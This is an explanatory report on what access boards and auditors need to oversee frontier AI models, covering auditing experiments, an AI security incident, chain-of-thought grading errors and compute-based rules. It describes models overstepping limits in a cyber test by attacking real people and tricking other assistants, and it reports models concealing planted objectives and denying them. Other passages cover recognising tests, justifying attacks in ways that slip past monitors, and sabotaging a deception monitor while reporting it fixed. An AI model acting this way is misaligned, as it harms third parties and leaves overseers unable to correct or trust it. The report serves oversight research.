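White-box access, the ability to inspect or change a model's internals, allows other tests. Testers can use gradients, which measure how a small change to an input would alter the output, to search systematically for inputs that produce harmful outputs. They can change the model's activations directly. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show.

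None of these tests requires a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any procedure on the model through the company's systems but can't copy the model. In their comparison of access types, this permits every test that full white-box access does.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more favourable to black-box access. They consider it the minimum every auditor should get and see advantages in it beyond protecting the company's secrets. An output shows what the system did, while other evidence is less conclusive. A pattern of activations that looks like deception, for instance, might have another explanation. Auditors can also use the same black-box test to compare different models, or to check one model after the company changes its training, and the test costs little enough to repeat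 continually. Cen and Alur accept that auditors can't learn from such tests what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits need more access.

To decide how much more, they suggest treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as that the model is dangerous, and decides what error rate is acceptable when rejecting it. The access required then depends on what it takes to reach that error rate. In the release example, where 90% of safe models pass, a board that releases after a pass expects

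8.1 − 20m

where m is the share of dangerous models that pass. The test is useful only if m is below 40.5%. If black-box testing achieves this, deeper access has to earn its place by lowering m further. Each percentage point is worth 0.2, which justifies at most 0.02 percentage points of extra theft risk if a theft costs 1,000.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues recommend more access for audits that need to be more thorough, and Cen and Alur offer a way to work out which audits those are.

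*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Tests this allows | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including versions without safety training; read its chain of thought; switch filters on and off | Topics in the training data, details of safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | Looking for obvious weaknesses; measuring abilities that refusals would hide | A minor update or a low-risk model |
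| AL2 | Fine-tune it on their own data; see the probability it gives each possible next word; see how filters respond | Detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | Drawing out hidden abilities; estimating how often rare behaviour occurs; attacking the safeguards | A large jump in abilities |
| AL3 | Read and change activations and gradients; choose what further training rewards; examine the filters directly | Full internal test reports and transcripts; a detailed breakdown of the training data | Attacks on the model's internal states; searching its internals for signs of dishonesty | A release decision that depends on the results |

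Seeing the probabilities at AL2 requires only a little extra access and can save testers a lot of work. Suppose a model begins its answer to some request with a harmful phrase once in a thousand attempts. A tester who can only read answers needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the phrase at least once. With the probabilities, the tester can calculate the phrase's rate directly.

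Evaluators need time as much as access. Charnock and colleagues allow at least 20 business days for the first two access levels and more for AL3, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed, so they would get little benefit from the deeper levels.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought companies could already offer AL2, and they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. They cite research on open models in which white-box access was the most useful kind for detecting models that deliberately do badly on tests. They based the levels on public information and their own reading of the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Researchers also apply the labels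 differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as intermediate, "grey-box" access, while Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning among the tests that need more than grey-box access. A director should therefore ask which tests the assessor could run rather than rely on the company's label.

### A model with a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an experiment on whether auditors could find an objective that a model was hiding. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, planted the objective themselves so they could grade the auditors' answers.

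Developers often use a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judges, to score a model's answers during training. The objective the researchers chose for their model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, was to do whatever it believed reward models scored highly, even if users would not want it. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 odd preferences in reward models, such as one for recipes with chocolate. Then they trained it to act on 47 of these preferences.

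The model also acted on the other five, and on new preferences it read about in a prompt, so the researchers described it as having an objective rather than a collection of habits. They also trained it to conceal the objective when questioned.

Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. The table shows how long each team took to find the invented documents, the key step in the investigation.

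| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Time spent | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Examined the model's internals | 1.5 hours | 1.5 researcher-hours |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Catalogued strange behaviour, then examined the internals | 11 hours | 31 researcher-hours |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but without the main tool for examining internals; in practice it only queried the model | Got the model to mention reward models, then searched the data | 6 hours | 10 researcher-hours |
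| 4 | Queries only | Never found them | More than 14 hours | More than 70 researcher-hours |

Team 1 used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into features that tend to respond to particular subjects. A researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features responded. One of them also responded to passages about the preferences of reward models, and this led the team to the documents.

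Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answer, ending with words such as "I should remember not to mention", and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models or the Oxford study. The team reached the documents slightly sooner by searching for a fictional name that kept recurring, but it was about to search for reward models and the Oxford study too.

Team 3 succeeded without using the weights, so the experiment is a weaker argument for giving them to auditors than it first appears. The main difference in access between Team 3 and Team 4 was the training data, which is a different kind of evidence from the model's behaviour. Team 4 could have succeeded with queries alone, because the model would list all 52 preferences if asked about the Oxford study by name. But without the data, the team had too many possible explanations to check and never learned what to ask.

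Team 1's speed also does not prove that auditors needed the model's internals. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search tool, when given Team 1's sentence, could find the documents without using the model. But searching for examples of the odd behaviour usually failed, while examining the internals could still work.

Only four teams took part, and they differed in size and background. The researchers had also stated the key facts plainly in the training data, which may have made the task unrealistically easy for anyone who could search it. A real unwanted objective might develop from many small influences, with no document that explains it. The experiment is stronger evidence that questioning a model can fail to reveal its goals. When asked about its hidden goals, the model denied having any, so a board that saw only records of such interviews would have been falsely reassured.

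Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a similar model that anyone can practise on. In March 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues reported a larger test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not admit to. An AI agent took the place of the human teams. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and could make up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

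The agent found the behaviour about 37% of the time through ordinary conversation. The best tools raised this above 50% and needed only the ability to query the target model. A second AI model wrote many varied prompts, and the target responded by continuing a piece of text or writing the user's side of a conversation. Tools for examining the target's internals had mixed results. The best of them raised the success rate from 0% to 88% for one group of models that subtly opposed AI regulation, but its answers about other models were often too vague to help.

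A file of ordinary tests could miss one of the hidden behaviours. The model enthusiastically praised Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, so a tester who never claimed to work at Anthropic would have seen nothing unusual. The agent had the model write the user's messages, and in some of them the user claimed to work there. When the agent tried those messages, it saw the difference.

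These results support hands-on access, but they weaken the argument that deeper access is always better, because real testers may not benefit from the extra evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that exposed the right clue often failed to help, because the agent used them only a few times or couldn't distinguish the clue from noise. Skilled people might do better than this agent. Until that is shown, a board with a limited tolerance for theft risk should probably fund extensive querying first, with the filters off and enough time, and approve work on the model's internals when the testers can explain what they expect to find.

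### Replaying the July 2026 incident

Testers may also have to rerun a model to understand something it has already done. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of AI agents' hacking abilities. In the test, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had given it internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards.

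In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

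The log contained the model's actions and its reasoning, in which it called the people it was attacking "personas". This suggested that the model had mistaken real people for characters in the exercise, but the log could not show whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a week after the incident, the Institute's researchers were still unsure when the model understood that its actions were real.

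To find out, the Institute's researchers replayed the incident with different information (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*). On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far, because its full history would be too long. The researchers left the task instructions unchanged. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

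In some runs, they then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the websites' responses so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

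These results count heavily against the innocent explanation. If the model had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fictional, the added information should have stopped it. An overseer who accepted the innocent explanation might have told the model more about who was real and resumed testing. The replays suggest that this would not have worked, that an explicit ban would have helped a great deal, and that the Institute also needed barriers to stop the remaining attacks from reaching anyone.

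The replays did not exactly reproduce the original situation. The added information contradicted other parts of the summary, and the model detected the contradiction in at least one run. Developers would also normally put a ban in the task instructions, where it might have influenced the model more.

Other models had the same problem as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they stated that attacking would harm real people. But the result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

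The researchers also examined the models' reasoning and found that, depending on the model, it explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack. Mythos 5 often justified its attack with bad arguments. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. Every argument that the researchers classed as clearly invalid pointed towards the maintainer being simulated.

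Such reasoning can also mislead a company's monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident at the company, because the model's reasoning included an excuse for it.

To do all this, the Institute needed the models' full chains of thought and permission to switch off their cyber filters, both of which are part of AL1. The replays did not require examining the weights. The researchers could not determine why the model's answers and actions differed, and said that doing so would require detailed information about its training.

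### Tests that a model recognises

Claude Opus 5.5 did much better in the replays than earlier Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that suspect this generally don't attack. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results.

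Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) compares the general problem to *King Lear*. The king divides his kingdom according to how much his daughters love him, but they know he is judging them.

The release example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a dangerous model recognises its tests a fraction r of the time and always passes when it does. The ordinary test then passes 10% + 90% × r of dangerous models, so a board that releases after a pass expects

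8.1 − 20(0.1 + 0.9r) = 6.1 − 18r

The test is worthless if r, the chance that the model recognises it as a test, is more than about 34%. A pass looks the same whatever r is, so the board can't estimate r from the results. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the chain of thought, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. They can also make the scenario more realistic and see whether the behaviour changes. Both checks require someone to read the raw transcripts or run the model again.

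An attack in a simulation still matters even if the model had correctly worked out that nothing was real, because Mythos 5 reasoned in the same way about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it thinks it is in a simulation. A board that follows this advice will discount a pass from a model that recognised the test, but will discount a failure much less.

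### Whether directors need access themselves

No director took part in any of these experiments. Someone who favors oversight through records could conclude that AI companies need skilled testers, and that giving directors access to the model would only create another way to steal it. This is right for nearly all directors. A director who can't design a replay or interpret a sparse autoencoder would learn little from an afternoon with the model, and might be reassured merely because its answers were polite.

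Testers also need enough access. In the planted-objective experiment, Team 4 spent more than 70 hours querying the model and did not find the objective. If the security team refuses access to everyone outside the project, hiring better testers won't solve the problem.

The directors also need the power to send a tester back with a new question. A director with no technical training could have read the July log and asked whether the model would have attacked if it had known the maintainer was real. Answering this took specialists, a simulated internet and many runs of the model. If directors can only choose among reports that managers have already commissioned, questions like this may go uninvestigated.

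Along with the tester's answer, the directors should learn what access the tester had and which methods they used. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing both. A failure to find a hidden objective is stronger evidence that none exists if the tester had two months with access to the chain of thought and permission to fine-tune the model than if they had three days of queries with the filters on.

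### What safety staff lose when they get only a report

Compartmentalization can leave safety staff in much the same position as directors. Staff who are not cleared for a project may receive only a finished report on its model, yet the company expects them to notice what is missing from the report.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) show how much information a report can lose. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations, scored each transcript and wrote an overall report. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

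The researcher classified all five models correctly. The overall report and average scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The missing evidence was in the transcripts, some of which contained explicit statements of intent to sabotage. In one test, a model had to repair a crashing program that monitored other AI systems for deception. It made the program's detection functions return nothing, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

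The automated agent had usually scored and summarised the individual transcripts correctly, but it lost the evidence when it combined them, because even the harmless models in this experiment behaved erratically. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts get the worst possible score of 10 and the rest get 1, the average rises only from 1 to 1.09, which is easy to mistake for noise. Treutlein and colleagues note that the saboteurs would have stood out if the harmless models had been as well behaved as those Anthropic releases. Still, a safety team that received only the averages would have missed two saboteurs that were not trying to hide.

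Staff who have only a report also can't follow up a suspicion. Someone with access to the model can notice an odd sentence in a transcript, change the scenario and try again, as the Institute did. Anthropic seems to have recognised this when it engaged METR to investigate Anthropic's own cybersecurity incidents. It gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed Anthropic employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

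A company can give its safety staff much of this without giving them access to everything. They can question a model and read its transcripts without learning the protected training method. If the transcripts themselves contain secrets, the company can divide the work, as the Institute and Anthropic did after the July incident. A few researchers from each organisation analysed the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group worked from redacted copies. The safety team would need at least one member in the smaller group to check the redactions.

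## Risk judgments that require code, training records or algorithms

The UK AI Security Institute's replays showed that Mythos 5 attacked people it could identify as real, but the researchers could not explain why without detailed information about its training. The cause may be the training data, the code that rewarded the model, or a method that Anthropic keeps secret. Some faults in training may not affect a model's test results, in which case a summary of the results can't reveal them.

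In its April 2026 alignment risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists ways a model could learn bad behaviour by accident. Some of these should leave signs in the records of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. For example, training may directly reward a model for passing a coding test by writing the expected answer into its code. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models that learned such tricks also misbehaved on unrelated tasks, as Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

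Overseers who read all of these records would still miss other causes. A bias can build up from training examples that each look harmless, or a model may have picked up the behaviour earlier, from the text it learned to predict. Anthropic thinks that earlier text is why Claude models have sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. Training records therefore provide evidence that a model's behaviour can't, but they aren't enough to show whether it is safe.

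### Separating a fact from the secret behind it

Suppose a company redesigns a model so that it reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. A director needs to know about this change because any monitoring that depends on reading the model's reasoning will stop working. Overseeing that risk doesn't require the details of the new design, which are an algorithmic secret.

Let d be the design, f(d) the fact that the director hears, and a*(d) the best decision for someone who knows the whole design. The director loses nothing by hearing only the fact if

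a*(d) = a*(d′) whenever f(d) = f(d′)

If the answer to the director's question is the same for two designs, the right vote must also be the same for both. If some unreadable designs are safe and others are not, knowing that a design is unreadable is not enough to decide the vote, and the director needs a second fact.

| What the overseer needs to know | What someone must examine | What can stay secret |
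|---|---|---|
| Whether the model still reasons in readable text | The design and samples of its reasoning | The design |
| Whether anything that scored the model could see its chain of thought | The inputs to the scoring code | How the company calculates the scores |
| How much less computing power this year's methods need for the same result | Comparable training runs | The methods |
| How much reinforcement learning the model went through | Training logs | Nothing, if the amount is itself the secret |

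In the last case, the company may still be able to give a limit or a comparison instead of the number, but even this is difficult for some evidence. In its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

### Training on the chain of thought

During reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be a simple program or another AI model, scores each of a model's attempts at a task. If the grader can see the chain of thought, and the model writes there that it plans to fake a result, the grader will probably give the attempt a low score. The model can then raise its score either by dropping the plan or by no longer writing it down. If it keeps the plan but stops writing it down, its reasoning looks better but becomes a worse guide to what it is doing.

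Developers therefore try to hide the chain of thought from graders, but both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that they exposed it by mistake. At Anthropic, a technical error gave the reward code access to it in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have made the model better at keeping secrets.

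Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases. One was a smaller technical error in training Opus 4.6. The other involved Claude Opus 4 and seems to have happened because Anthropic had not made clear whether staff should avoid training against the chain of thought.

OpenAI found its mistake by building a system to detect this kind of exposure and running it on past training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (recorded attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

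The routine records that a board receives would not have shown either company's mistake. Launch dates, compute use and test scores don't show what a grader could see, and an incident log omits mistakes that nobody has noticed. The evidence was in the text that each company's software sent to the graders. Redwood Research guesses that checking 100 random samples of this text would probably have caught the 8% error. The table shows the chance of finding at least one exposed chain of thought in 100 random samples from all of the training.

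| Case | Share exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 8% | More than 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6, the smaller error | Less than 0.01% | Less than 1% |

The check works only if the person doing it knows that graders should not see the chain of thought, which was apparently unclear at the time of Opus 4. Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the score changes. Someone has to run the reward code for this test, but the board doesn't need to see the code and can receive the result as a yes or no.

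The exact wording of a company's assurance matters. METR's spring 2026 assessment of four companies relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. A company that had accidentally trained its models this way could truthfully make the same statement.

### How much harm the mistake did

OpenAI gave two reasons to think its mistake had done little damage. Letting the graders see the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on their scores, and a measure of how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry it would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

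But Redwood also described how the damage could be serious even if both findings were true. Suppose the model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalizes it only in those. During training, the model might learn not to mention the goal, while the rest of its reasoning and the monitoring score stay the same. Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had suppressed something like this.

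In this scenario the grader penalises the model in 0.1% of 1.5% of trajectories, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Whether these penalties are enough to change the model depends on the total number of trajectories, and OpenAI does not publish the scale of its reinforcement learning because it is commercially sensitive. Redwood called this scale the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account.

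OpenAI instead offered a comparison with experiments in which it deliberately trained models using graders that could see the chain of thought. It reported that all but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model. This is a good way to give partial information about a number while keeping it secret. Redwood found the comparison convincing for the kinds of reasoning OpenAI had tested, such as how confident the model sounded, but thought that training might suppress rare mentions of bad goals at a different speed. Redwood also said that OpenAI's evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

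A board with a cleared reviewer could learn more, because the reviewer could look up the actual number and say whether it changes the conclusion. If the reviewer is an employee who already has access to the training logs, this check should barely increase the risk of theft.

A clean answer would not prove that the chain of thought is reliable. Redwood notes that companies partly train new models on the outputs of older ones, so a model could inherit reasoning that hides things. Training a model to give more agreeable answers can also affect the reasoning that comes before them. Anthropic started Mythos Preview's training with transcripts from earlier Claude models, so an overseer would also need to know how those models were trained.

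### Compute use as a stand-in for capability

Boards and regulators have often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, as a rough measure of how capable a model will be. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that governments were basing their AI laws largely on the assumption that more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, leads to more advanced abilities. Training compute is attractive to overseers because a company can report one number without describing its methods.

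But better methods let a company train an equally capable model with less compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that this figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning. As noted in a reply there, "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos, to have used more.

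Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If so, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability after t years is

C(t) = C(0) / 6ᵗ

If the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A director who sees that the company's training runs are the same size after a year might conclude that its models are no more capable, even though the company has in effect had six times as much compute.

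Gains in training efficiency also weaken legal thresholds based on training compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months, so the lower threshold would only delay the problem.

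The overseer could correct for this by asking how much more efficient the company's methods have become. An employee can work that out from training runs and report the factor without explaining the methods. Rivals would learn something from the factor about how far ahead the company is, which is a reason to give it to directors before publishing it. Directors can still use compute logs to find models they haven't heard of, by looking for large training runs that aren't on any project list.

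### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a measure that would account for better pretraining methods without disclosing them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

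A model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. With natural logarithms, this means that it was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

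OpenAI measured this on its own internal source code. Nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement without seeing that code, so even this simple record depends on a protected asset. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could easily solve this problem by assembling a shared set of text for testing every company. Pachocki accepted that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

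Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore stop GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little change in OpenAI's figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although they have improved quickly since. A director who followed only these figures would have missed most of what happened in that period.

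Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite as soon as the test text contains one, but it could still be extremely capable. A company could also do this less obviously. Suppose one symbol makes up 1% of the test text, and the company trains the model to give it a probability of one in a billion instead of one half. The loss rises by

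0.01 × ln(0.5 / 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.20

which is a fifth of GPT-3.5's entire loss, from changing how the model handles a single symbol.

Larsen and colleagues say that to catch this, competent auditors would have to read the pretraining algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Overseers who haven't seen these secrets can rely on the number only if someone who has seen them vouches for it. Even then, auditors might disagree about whether an unusual way of splitting text into tokens was a trick or an improvement.

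The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely than pretraining to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

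Larsen and colleagues support a limit on perplexity despite its faults, because they expect people to notice the worst cheating and improve the standard. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit prevented them from using. A thief who stole these algorithms could use them at once. The limit would therefore make the company's algorithmic secrets more sensitive, and a board that adopted it should expect to spend more on protecting them.

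### Volkswagen's diesel software

Carmakers' engine software can be used to compare testing a product with reading its code. In 2013 Gregory Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of two Volkswagen diesel cars on the road. One emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory.

The road tests showed that the laboratory results were a poor guide to normal driving, but they did not reveal why. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update. Regulators kept testing and refused to approve the next year's diesel models without a better explanation. In September 2015, the company admitted that its software recognised official tests.

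In *How They Did It*, Contag and colleagues (2017) worked out how the software cheated on emissions tests. They analysed about 900 versions of engine software and found a possible cheating function in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years. Volkswagen's code compared the distance a car had covered over time with the known patterns of official tests, and changed how the engine ran if the two stopped matching. They also found a different function in Fiat Chrysler's software.

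The emissions on the road gave the regulators enough reason to withhold approval, so they did not need the code for that decision. They needed it to answer other questions, such as exactly what triggered the change and which other versions of the software contained the function. Road tests could have suggested answers, but testers would have had to guess the right conditions and try them on every model of car.

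While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there will always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The Volkswagen case supports Google's claim when the goal is to detect that a product performs badly, but not when the goal is to learn why or where else the same fault exists. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with access to code, data and documentation can trace a problem to the developer's decisions and design better tests because they know where to look.

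Unlike engine software, an AI model's weights contain no written instruction to behave well if it is being tested. The closer equivalent is the code that trains and rewards the model, which an engineer can read. Independent researchers extracted engine software from cars, as any buyer can, but an AI company keeps its training code on its own machines. Outsiders can't do a similar analysis unless the company agrees to give them access or the law requires it to.

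### What a trusted insider can report

One reply is that the board can rely on a trusted insider instead of seeing the code itself. An employee who already works with the training system can read the code and report the relevant fact, with almost no added risk of theft. Gomez and colleagues note that using in-house auditors, or an in-house lead with outside specialists, exposes fewer secrets than hiring an outside firm for everything, but raises more doubts about independence. For a question like "could any grader see the chain of thought?", this is probably the best arrangement available.

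This approach works less well when nobody knows what to ask. Anthropic's insiders had all the access they needed and had already found the smaller error in Opus 4.6, but they had not discovered the larger one that affected the same model. Redwood speculates that many groups were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. A board can reduce the problem by making one person responsible for those checks and giving that person some time to read code without a specific question in mind.

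The insider may also lack clearance for the project where the fault is. I know of no public case in which this hid a training error, but the Anthropic error shows how it could. The exposed episodes came only from three kinds of task, so a reviewer cleared for everything except those three could check any number of samples and find nothing. The high chance of detection in the table applies only if the reviewer can draw samples from all of the training.

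Outside evaluators can have the same blind spot. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. This standard is generous if those teams can enter every project, but otherwise the evaluators will be shut out of the same projects.

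Finally, the evidence may be open to interpretation, leaving the insider no single fact to report. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. If an insider then sends the board a one-line answer, the directors can't examine the judgment behind it. They should ask a second cleared reviewer to look at the same evidence separately, and ask both reviewers to list the projects they couldn't access.

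## Using an asset without receiving a copy

A trusted insider can answer many of a board's questions about a secret, but the board then depends on somebody the company employs. Other arrangements let an outsider use a model, or check a fact about it, while the company keeps the only copy. They are meant to lower Δp, the added chance of a leak. In the release example, hands-on work was worth an extra 1.8 and a theft would mean a loss of 1,000. If giving the assessor a copy of the weights added 0.5 percentage points to the chance of theft, the expected loss would be 5, which is more than the work is worth, and the board should refuse. If doing the same work on the company's machines added only 0.05 points, the expected loss would be 0.5 and the board should agree.

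### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the general aim, which it calls structured transparency. A system has this property to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. With a bomb-sniffing dog, for example, the handler learns whether a bag contains explosives but nothing else about its contents.

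Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts and illustrate each with a mailed letter. The table applies the five parts to the case of a board that wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company wants to protect the model's weights. The assessor wants to protect the test questions, because they contain dangerous details and the company could use them to train the model to pass the test.

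| Part | In a letter | In the weapons test |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | The assessor never sees the weights, and the company never sees the questions |
| Output privacy | Leaving sensitive details out of the letter | The board learns how much the model helped, but not the instructions it wrote |
| Input verification | The signature | The board can check that the assessor tested the model the company plans to release, with the questions that experts approved |
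| Output verification | The wax seal | The board can check that the whole test ran and produced the reported score |
| Flow governance | A safe whose combination only the recipient knows | Nobody can change the questions, run extra ones or redirect the result without the agreed permissions |

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) points out that privacy alone can leave recipients unable to check what they receive. A director who doubts the model's score may want to read its answers, but an answer that shows real help would also contain dangerous instructions. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. Similarly, someone who uses a driver's licence to prove their age has to show the whole card, because the date of birth alone wouldn't be accepted as proof.

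The usual solution is to have a third party read everything and vouch for the result. But then one more person could misuse the information, and someone has to check on that person too. Trask and colleagues argue that newer technical methods can sometimes avoid these problems.

### Supervised access through an interface

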